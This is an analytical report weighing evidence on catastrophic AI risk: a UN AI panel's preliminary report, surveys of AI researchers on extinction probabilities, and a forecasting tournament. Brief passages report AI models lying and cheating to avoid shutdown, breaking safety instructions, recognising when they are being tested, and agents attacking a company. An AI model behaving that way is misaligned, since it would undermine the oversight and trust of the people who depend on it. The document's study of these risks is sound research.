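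The panel's members accept that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but they list the extent of the danger from biological weapons among the things science poorly understands.

The statements about control are worded more strongly than their citations justify. The paragraph in which the members write that the risk "grows significantly" has no citation. They cite a 2024 survey of AI deception for the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. They cite a theoretical paper from 2015 for the claim that methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped, but a paper that old can't be evidence of what methods existed in 2026. The claims are probably true, and better evidence was available, some of it in the 2026 International AI Safety Report. A government official who followed the footnotes would be less convinced than the evidence warrants.

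The Preliminary Report also relies on the International AI Safety Report for several points, including the evidence dilemma and the dependence of safety assurance on developers' goodwill. Bengio led that report and co-chairs this panel. The agreement of 40 people from 37 countries adds some weight, since most of them had no part in the earlier work. But the two reports draw on much of the same research, so it would be a mistake to count them as separate confirmations.

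### How fast the figures aged

According to the executive summary, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months, and if this continued, agents would "soon" manage tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. A later chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months over the longer run and 4.6 months since October 2024. The data came from the evaluator METR, which by November put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

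The difference sounds small until it compounds. If $d$ is the doubling time in months, task length grows over a year by a factor of

$$2^{12/d}$$

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Slow end of the panel's range | 3.3 times |
| 4.6 months | The panel's chart, since October 2024 | 6.1 times |
| 4 months | Fast end of the panel's range | 8 times |
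| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 10 times |

A ministry that planned in July around the slow end of the panel's range would have expected agents to handle tasks about three times as long a year later. METR's November figure implied tasks ten times as long. METR had by then introduced new and harder tasks, so some of the change may come from the test rather than the models. Still, less than five months after the report's publication, the newest estimate was outside the panel's range, and the best public models could finish some tasks of more than three working days.

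The passages on control also became outdated. The panel's members wrote in July that AI systems had violated safety instructions "in laboratory settings", but that same month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### The climate panel as a model

Journalists and diplomats often compare the UN panel to the IPCC. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Oweke explains how much the two differ. He wrote it before the report came out. He knows the negotiations firsthand because he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI.

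| | IPCC | UN AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and the text | Approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Hear updates but approve nothing |
| Uncertainty | Fixed terms for confidence and likelihood | No fixed terms |
| Time per assessment | Six to seven years | One year, with briefs in between |
| Who makes the rules | All member states, in a plenary | The panel's own co-chairs and vice-chairs |
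| Conflicts of interest | Confidential declarations, which a standing committee reviews | Compulsory declarations, with no duty to publish them |

After line-by-line approval, a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegation accepted. Approval also takes time and political bargaining, and Oweke reports that it has become harder as climate policy has become more divisive. During the talks on the AI panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and a bigger part in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely won, so governments could not water down the July report, though none has committed itself to the report.

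Reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs on whether a panel barred from making recommendations can achieve much. An AFP reporter said that 30 years ago the IPCC had also concentrated on explaining the science, that "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had since turned to telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that truth and preferences are different and that mixing them distorts the truth, citing the wrangling over the IPCC's summary as an example. This is a good argument for keeping governments away from the wording, but a weaker defence of the report as published, because the panel's members sometimes give advice in it. They write that agentic AI "demands action", and they call a UN-based forum for dialogue with AI developers a promising option.

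A six-year cycle was never realistic for AI. Even at the slowest doubling time in the panel's range, task length would double about ten times in six years, a thousandfold increase. But a long cycle allows time for several rounds of review, which the AI panel gave up by reporting sooner.

Graded language would have been much easier to provide. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to its main findings, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses defined terms: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. In its key sentence, the AI panel writes only that catastrophic outcomes "may" follow, which could mean one chance in two or one in ten thousand. Nobody can responsibly put a likelihood on loss of control from the published literature alone, but the panel could have graded its confidence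 in simpler claims, such as that models recognise when they are being tested.

Neither body is very open about conflicts of interest. Candidates for the AI panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests before appointment and keep doing so afterwards, but the resolution doesn't require the UN to show the declarations to anyone outside it. Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at big American technology companies. The UN's *Panel Members* page lists Bengio as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop safer kinds of AI. These positions are public, but readers can't see members' shareholdings, consulting fees or research grants.

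### The dispute over independence

The sharpest criticism came on 8 July from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that such a body's value lies entirely in its independence, and that this panel has asked the public to take its independence on trust. They stress that they have no evidence of capture. They object to missing information about how much each donor gave and on what conditions, what interests each member holds, and how members decide when they disagree. They also find it awkward that a panel warning about the concentration of power in rich countries and technology firms depends on money from three rich governments and a technology fortune.

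The article discloses that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. An editor's note adds that the site that published the article has also received Omidyar funding.

Their case on government influence is weaker where they say it is unclear whether states filter the panel's output as they do the IPCC's summaries. The resolution contains no approval step, the report's disclaimer says the members had full discretion over its content, and each member has promised not to take instructions from any government. The influence of the UN itself remains an open question. Oweke writes that member states wanted to draw on many agencies and were unwilling to hand the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has policy aims of its own. But the July report names that office as coordinator. The people who helped draft the report answered to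 the panel on substance, which is a sensible safeguard, but Tucker and colleagues want a formal firewall between the science and the secretariat.

Their objection that the report smooths over disagreement is the most important one for existential risk. The panel says its job is to document both consensus and disagreement. It does this quite well in economics, where the report presents both a fall in young Americans' employment and Danish data showing almost no effect, and gives growth forecasts that differ tenfold. But it records no disagreement about loss of control, and doesn't include the topic among the seven evidence gaps listed at the end. Five months earlier, the International AI Safety Report had described expert views on the subject ranging from "implausible" to worth serious attention. The panel's 40 members may all have agreed, but it seems more likely that some did not. A list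 of their reasons for disagreeing would have helped governments more than the agreed paragraph does.

Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises companies for assessing their own models and then relies on the companies' results. This criticism is fair for the section on cybersecurity, which draws heavily on Anthropic's accounts of its own model, but less fair for the doubling time, since METR doesn't build AI models. Company evidence is often the only evidence there is, so the panel can't just leave it out. It could easily warn readers by putting asterisks beside company-linked references, as the International AI Safety Report does.

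The critics also ask why frontier AI and catastrophic risk get so much prominence when existing harms get "much thinner treatment", and they suspect that the emphasis follows the research interests of prominent members. The page counts don't support the claim of thinner treatment. Human rights and democracy have a three-page chapter, as do culture and child safety, while catastrophic misuse and loss of control share their three-page chapter with electricity and water consumption. The critics' request for a published method of choosing topics is still reasonable, as are most of their other proposals, including records of how the members reached their conclusions, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and pooled funding that no single donor can tie to a particular output.

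Their accusation that the panel dismisses existing laws such as the EU's AI Act is weaker, because the panel's members say that most of the instruments needed already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

The co-chairs' remarks at the launch, a week before this criticism, address only some of it. Bengio explained why the panel makes no recommendations, and Ressa explained why a group of 40 ends up near the centre. Neither explained how the members had settled their disputes. Oweke had argued that the choices made before the first full annual report, due in 2027, would determine the panel's authority.

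### Geneva

The UN timed the release for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, where the panel was to present its findings to governments. More than 30 members were due to attend. The resolution required little of this first meeting beyond discussion and a summary by its two co-chairs. Formal consultations on what governments can agree on come with the second dialogue, in New York in 2027, so the Geneva meeting could not show whether the report would change policy.

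Governments had made their concerns clearer on 19 June, when the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly. Bengio recalled that member states asked many questions about the AI divide, the concentration of power and national sovereignty. These are more immediate worries than loss of control for a country that can't build or inspect the most advanced systems.

UN leaders gave the advice that the panel could not. Guterres told governments not to wait. In a press release (United Nations, 2026), the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the report's findings on inequality as "independently verified", which is too strong for a review of other people's research.

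### The warning about "apocalyptic" rhetoric

By September the public debate had become much more intense. Jacob Coxon, a former employee of Anthropic and OpenAI, said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Euronews' *UN rights chief warns AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reported on 7 September that the UN's human rights chief had spoken of a possible "existential risk to humanity". A week later the UN called for urgent action against "unprecedented risks", according to Digital Journal's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

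On 21 September an AFP reporter asked panel members in New York about statements like Coxon's. New Vision ran the agency's story as *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), which quotes three members. Joëlle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said scientists should work out what they know and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa complained that people talk about AI risk as though either everyone will die or nothing matters. Bengio said that "someone else can also shout very loudly", and asked for a rational worldwide discussion that includes both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

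The word "apocalyptic" was the agency's and does not appear in any of the quotations. The three speakers also made slightly different points. Barral objected to fear. She works for a company that builds the technology, which doesn't make her wrong but is the sort of interest that would be listed in a published declaration of interests. Ressa criticized the all-or-nothing debate, although she had said in July's press release that the risks "to our species" were too high, which went further than anything in the report.

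Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation. This is consistent with his July statement that science can't guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm, since the lack of a guarantee doesn't indicate how likely the harm is. It is also consistent with his speech to the Security Council two days later, which was alarming but mostly about things that AI agents had already done. It fits less well with the Preliminary Report, which omits the disagreement he described.

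Coxon had made a claim about what AI developers believe. The panel's members had not polled anyone, so they could object to the tone of the debate but had no figures to confirm or correct his claim.

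## Surveys of thousands of AI researchers

Large surveys are one way to check claims like Coxon's about what AI developers believe. The best-known come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

In 2012 and 2013, before the AI Impacts surveys, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts, asking when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive and what risks it would bring. The median respondent gave such intelligence an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050. AI Impacts asks about the same subjects but selects participants by whether they have recently published in leading AI venues, so the organisers have no say over individuals.

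### How the 2023 survey worked

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues identified about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. The survey ran in October 2023, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper in 2025.

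According to AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the survey team tested whether payment would raise the response rate by offering $50 to one random group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered money responded at a much higher rate, so the team offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. The invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to open it.

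Nobody received every question. Software randomly assigned people to different topics and to different wordings of the same question. The groups that saw different wordings should therefore have held similar views on average, so a large gap between their answers probably came from the wording.

### The answers on extinction

Each participant was asked one of three questions about extinction. The first asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The second asked for the probability of the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The third was the same as the first, but with a limit of 100 years.

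In a broader question, everyone was also asked to suppose that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
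| Inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, supposing high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, which pulled the means above the medians. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance.

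The answers are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could ruin humanity's future, so the second question should have produced a lower probability than the first. Its median was instead twice as high, as it had been in 2022, perhaps because the mention of control brought a vivid story to mind. The mean answer to the broader question, 9%, also looks too low. That question supposed that very powerful machines exist, which ought to raise the probability of disaster. One likely reason for the low figure is that respondents also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

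The wording of the question could double the median, so 5% is not a precise measurement. But the median was at least 5% for every version. On the broader question, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Other surveys that Grace and colleagues cite found lower or similar levels of concern. In 2019, researchers from two of the same conferences gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, 36% of a sample of language-technology researchers agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The 36% can't be added to the table above, because a catastrophe on that scale is a different threshold from extinction and agreeing that it is plausible doesn't give it a probability.

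### 2047 or 2116

In their survey, Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both definitions concerned what was feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

The combined forecasts gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. Yet full automation should become feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

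Respondents were randomly assigned one of the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But nothing suggests that one group would have given much earlier dates than the other if both had answered the same question. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave later dates for jobs than for tasks, but they suggest that the context of the questions may explain part of the gap. The question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Respondents most often named one in computing and mathematics, which is close to their own work. Somebody who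 has just thought of a very hard job may well choose a later date for all jobs.

A second framing effect is easier to isolate. Half the participants estimated the number of years until the chance of a milestone reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 40. For high-level machine intelligence, the chance reached 50% in 17 years under the first format and 34 years under the second. The published date of 2047 combines answers from both formats.

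Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which came before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the forecast moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. It had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. But the choice between two reasonable ways of asking the question made a difference of 17 years.

AI Impacts varied the content of its extinction questions but always asked for a percentage. Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 forecasting tournament, found that the format can greatly change the answers that members of the public give. When they asked for the probability of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they gave examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median fell by a factor of 750,000, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). The second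 median was therefore about 1 in 15 million.

Grace answers this worry in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods. She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. She adds that she knows of only one study with this result, and that people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers. The rounding argument is convincing, but it assumes that people have a real guess to round. Some may have no settled estimate until they see the scale in the question. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the general public, but they have never taken the "1 in X" version of this survey.

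### What AI has done since

Respondents gave all these answers in October 2023. Their clearest miss so far is in mathematics. As a group, they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On the chart in Grace and colleagues' paper, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving such a problem is after 2047.

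In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which he had found with the company's Claude model. Understanding AI reported it in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A strict judge might not count the proof, because the survey's milestone required a solution "without more input from humans" and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but the forecast still looks far too slow.

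Respondents may also have been too cautious in forecasting the automation of their own profession. Of the four occupations in the survey, they expected AI researcher to be automated last, after surgeon. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* ("The age of AI developing AI"), a Korean news report by 정 (2026), states that AI wrote less than 10% of the code that Anthropic's developers approved in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development tasks that AI finished with people only supervising rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A job is more than its separable tasks, so these figures don't show that machines can replace AI researchers, but they are hard to reconcile with a forecast that this will happen after 2047.

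Experts surveyed more recently have made similar mistakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33% of the hard problems on a programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of those problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so later sets could be harder.

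In 2023 the median respondent gave one argument for an "intelligence explosion" about an even chance of being broadly correct. The argument is that AI that does nearly all research would speed up its own improvement, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) judges that the abilities of today's systems make such self-improvement plausible, notes that companies are starting to pursue it, and argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out.

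None of this shows that the researchers underestimated the probability of extinction, since a person can be wrong about when powerful AI will come and still be right about how dangerous it is. But some of them may have assumed that safety researchers would have decades to work, and might answer differently now.

### The people who did not answer

Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) had a 15% response rate among researchers with working addresses. One reader suspected in a comment that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had been less likely to open the survey and would have answered differently. AI Impacts replies that 15% is normal or better for a survey with so many invitations. That is a fair defence of the team's effort, but a sample with a normal response rate can still be biased.

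The effect is easy to calculate. On the broader question, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If $x$ is the share of non-respondents who would have done the same, the share among everyone the team reached is

$$0.15 \times 58\% + 0.85x$$

The true median would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given an answer of at least 5%, which is only nine or ten percentage points below the share of respondents who did. If only 19% of non-respondents would have given such an answer, the share among all researchers would be about a quarter. Even if none would have, more than 1,500 published AI researchers did. Non-response could therefore change the median, but there is no doubt that a large group of researchers is worried.

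To look for such a difference, Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about one in ten of the researchers in either group. People from Asia were also less likely to respond, and respondents who took their first degree there gave a higher median probability of extinction, 10%. Correcting for their lower response rate would probably raise the overall figure a little.

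The survey had few respondents from industry, which matters for a claim like Coxon's about the people who build AI. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%, so there is no evidence here that company researchers as a whole were more alarmed than academics in 2023. The results don't show what the staff of a few leading companies thought.

A better test is to compare respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. Someone who has barely considered the social effects of very advanced AI is unlikely to have joined the survey to campaign about them. AI Impacts reports that respondents who had thought little or very little about the matter gave the same 5% median for extinction as the whole group, so it is very unlikely that committed worriers produced that median. Among people who had thought about it a lot, the median was 9%. They may have learned something that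 raised their estimate, or they may have thought about it because they were already worried.

The paper also has a table that shows a much wider gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject, and 34% of those who had thought little about it, giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. The medians are safer to quote, because these percentages conflict with the overall 38%. Together they would mean that almost none of the hundreds of respondents who had thought a moderate amount about the subject gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance.

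### Objections from other researchers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected the main criticisms soon after the first results appeared in January 2024. Some researchers suspected that the survey's funding had influenced its questions. The funders included Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

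Grace told the magazine that her colleagues' beliefs about AI vary more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction. AI Impacts later added that funding for such work is easy to find, and that much of the survey's money went on payments designed to reduce bias. These replies make deliberate distortion seem unlikely, but they don't rule out the subtler worry that people who already care about extinction will choose to ask about it. Readers can check the questions, since the team published them all, along with the anonymised answers.

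Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. The broader question on outcomes does make that assumption, but the three extinction questions do not, and their mean answers were higher.

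Dietterich's refusal is an example of the bias that critics fear, since he left because of the subject of the questions. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. AI Impacts notes that these people could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentions extinction, so few are likely to have left for Dietterich's reason.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, objecting that the questions speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace partly agrees, writing in her *FAQ* that it isn't clear what sort of "extremely bad outcomes" people had in mind, and that there is some evidence that literal extinction was only a small part of them. The January 2024 headlines that AI had a 5% chance of wiping out humanity therefore overstated the results, since the answers also covered permanent disempowerment.

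Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply than busy senior ones. She was right about this, but it seems to make little difference to the results. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average, yet 59% of those who responded gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with more than 20 years in their field. The choice of venues is harder to defend. Adding four venues in 2023 barely changed the results, but none of them specialises in ethics, and ethics researchers might be more concerned about present harms.

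Dietterich's most damaging criticism is that most participants were probably not doing careful risk analysis. Nobody asked them to justify their numbers, and 16 minutes for the whole survey left little time for analysis. Grace largely agrees, treating the answers as rough estimates that call for more dedicated study. She says they are mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. The survey does that well, but it is a much weaker basis for using the 5% figure in a government's cost-benefit calculation.

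### An open question

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London, avoided probabilities. The team wrote to 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on an open research repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They offered no payment and kept the survey open for a month in June and July 2024. They analysed 4,260 responses, more than AI Impacts had received.

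One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Researchers sorted 3,718 answers into categories by hand, putting some in more than one.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
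| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues see the 3% figure as a corrective to the attention existential risk gets in the media and in policy. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, goes further and answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

That answer doesn't follow, because the question allowed each person only one main worry and so couldn't show how many were also concerned about extinction. A researcher who wrote about keeping AI under human control could also have been counted under "alignment and control", although loss of control is one of the main routes to an existential catastrophe. Adding that category would bring the total to about 7%, which is still small.

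A researcher can put a 5% chance on a permanent disaster and still worry most about something else, such as misinformation, which is already here and which they may see every day. Similarly, a homeowner might think there is a 5% chance that a flood will one day destroy the house, but worry most about the mortgage.

AI Impacts' own results support this explanation. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years, 86% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. More than half of those asked also thought people's fears about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. As a group, then, the researchers who gave sizeable probabilities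 of extinction were more concerned about ordinary harms and rather dismissive of other people's fears.

Each team has criticised the other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking researchers for predictions treats them as having privileged access to the future, and hides the uncertainty and variety of their views. That complaint is reasonable for a headline median, but less so for the full results, which show a very wide spread. AI Impacts points out that the UCL team had a response rate of only 4% and reported no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. The UCL paper gives a rate of 7.6%, but this includes every survey that was started, and the responses analysed make up 4.3% of the invitations.

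The two surveys are useful for different purposes. The UCL question is better for learning which problems researchers want governments to deal with first, because it didn't suggest any answers. But the responses don't show how likely researchers think an existential catastrophe is, since an unlikely but terrible event may be nobody's main worry and still deserve a great deal of preparation.

### Slowing down

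Opinion may have shifted since these surveys. Sandle (7 November 2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Of 675 respondents, 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower", and the survey did not offer stopping as an option.

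A rise from 35% to more than half would be a major change, but the two results can't establish a rise unless the samples and questions are comparable. A survey sent to safety researchers would produce a high figure whatever the rest of the field thought. A question that mentioned self-improving AI before asking about speed might do the same. "Slowing or stopping" also combines people who want a little more caution with people who want a halt, and a government would need to know how many want each.

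Repeating the 2023 question with the same kind of sample would be a better test. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts' blog still listed none in January 2026. Even the 2024 answers predate the intrusions of summer 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

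## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its accuracy so far

AI Impacts' survey took researchers about 16 minutes, and nobody asked them to defend their numbers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, had far fewer participants, but they spent months writing down their reasons, reading other people's and revising their forecasts. They could win money for accuracy and persuasiveness. The organisers hoped that specialists and superforecasters would learn from each other and that their forecasts would converge, but they barely did. The outcomes known so far don't show which group's extinction forecasts are more believable.

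### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, planned the tournament with Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls that many people were citing a table of risks from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. The estimates were Ord's alone, and Karger could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group about all the main risks at once. Karger's CV lists grants of $1.5 million from the Musk Foundation and $200,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for the tournament.

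The tournament had 169 participants. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with AI specialists working alongside experts on nuclear weapons, biology and climate. In the third stage, the organisers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could revise their own once more. By the end, participants had written more than five million words.

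Every participant had to forecast the existential risks up to 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, on subjects such as the cost of the largest AI training run, and could choose to answer more. The institute set money aside to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate forecasts about those years. It also gave cash prizes for the comments and explanations that teammates voted most useful.

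### Paying for answers that nobody can check

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, because a small bonus payable in 2100 would motivate almost nobody.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) illustrates the incentive with an example. Anna, Bob and Charlie must each forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They can't confer, and they win a prize only if all three answers match.

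If all three write 0, they win, and anyone who switches alone loses the prize for everyone. The same is true if they all write 100 million or 500 million, so the prize by itself gives nobody a reason to work hard. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does. They can then win only by doing the modelling too and reaching the same answer. So the method works if people believe that those they are predicting are seriously trying to find the truth. The tournament's organisers therefore asked for predictions about superforecasters and experts instead of random members of the public.

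On each long-range question, participants gave their own forecast, then predicted what superforecasters and experts in the field would say. The institute rewarded the two predictions but not the participant's own forecast. The published medians come mainly from participants' own forecasts, so Hadshar's description of the long-range forecasts as "incentivized" is only indirectly true. For example, a specialist who thought there was a 20% chance that AI would cause extinction would earn the full reward for correctly predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4% and AI specialists 3%, and her own 20% would not affect her pay.

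Asking forecasters separately for their own belief and for their prediction of the other team's answer at least lets them be honest. In the original method, a forecaster submits only one number, so someone who believes 20% but expects the other team to say 1% scores best by writing 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that people with good track records have no reason to expect bias from one another. That seems reasonable for elections, but on AI many superforecasters and specialists thought the other group was badly wrong.

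A related problem is that forecasters have a reason to ignore evidence that they think the others haven't seen. The proposed remedy is large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is

$$0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$$

This works for a fact that anyone would recognise as important, but much less well for an insight that takes years of technical experience to appreciate, or that most people read and reject.

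Reciprocal scoring has worked well on questions whose answers could be checked. Karger and his colleagues assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three groups of 500 and gave them short-range questions. They paid one group for accuracy, paid another for predicting what superforecasters would say, and gave the third no reward for accuracy. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try harder, but it doesn't show that superforecasters' answers are a good target on a subject where nobody knows whether those answers are right.

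In the tournament, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. Among AI specialists, the median for extinction by 2100 was 3%, but it was 0.24% among the fifth with the best reciprocal scores. That fifth was only five people, so the difference is weak evidence that better forecasters were less worried. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting each other, perhaps because they are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. And if people tend to assume that others think as they do, anyone far from the consensus will get a low score, even if the consensus is wrong.

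Predictions about other people's views are also easy to confuse with the views themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise a later report on its AI expert panel because of an error involving such a question, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### What the two groups forecast

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. The second definition is slightly broader than literal extinction but excludes permanent disempowerment, which the AI Impacts questions included, so the two sets of figures don't measure the same thing.

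The table shows median forecasts for 2100 at the end of the tournament. The all-cause figures, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, cover experts in every field, while the AI figures cover only AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Experts in all fields | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | | 1% |
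| Catastrophe from AI | | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | | 3% | 0.38% |

Only about 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI, so their medians are much less secure than those of the 88 superforecasters.

People often confuse the medians for extinction from AI with those for extinction from any cause. At one point in his interview, Karger himself gave the AI figures as 6% and 1%, which are the medians for any cause, though he gave the right ones elsewhere. The mistake is easy to make because the AI specialists' first median for extinction from AI was also 6%.

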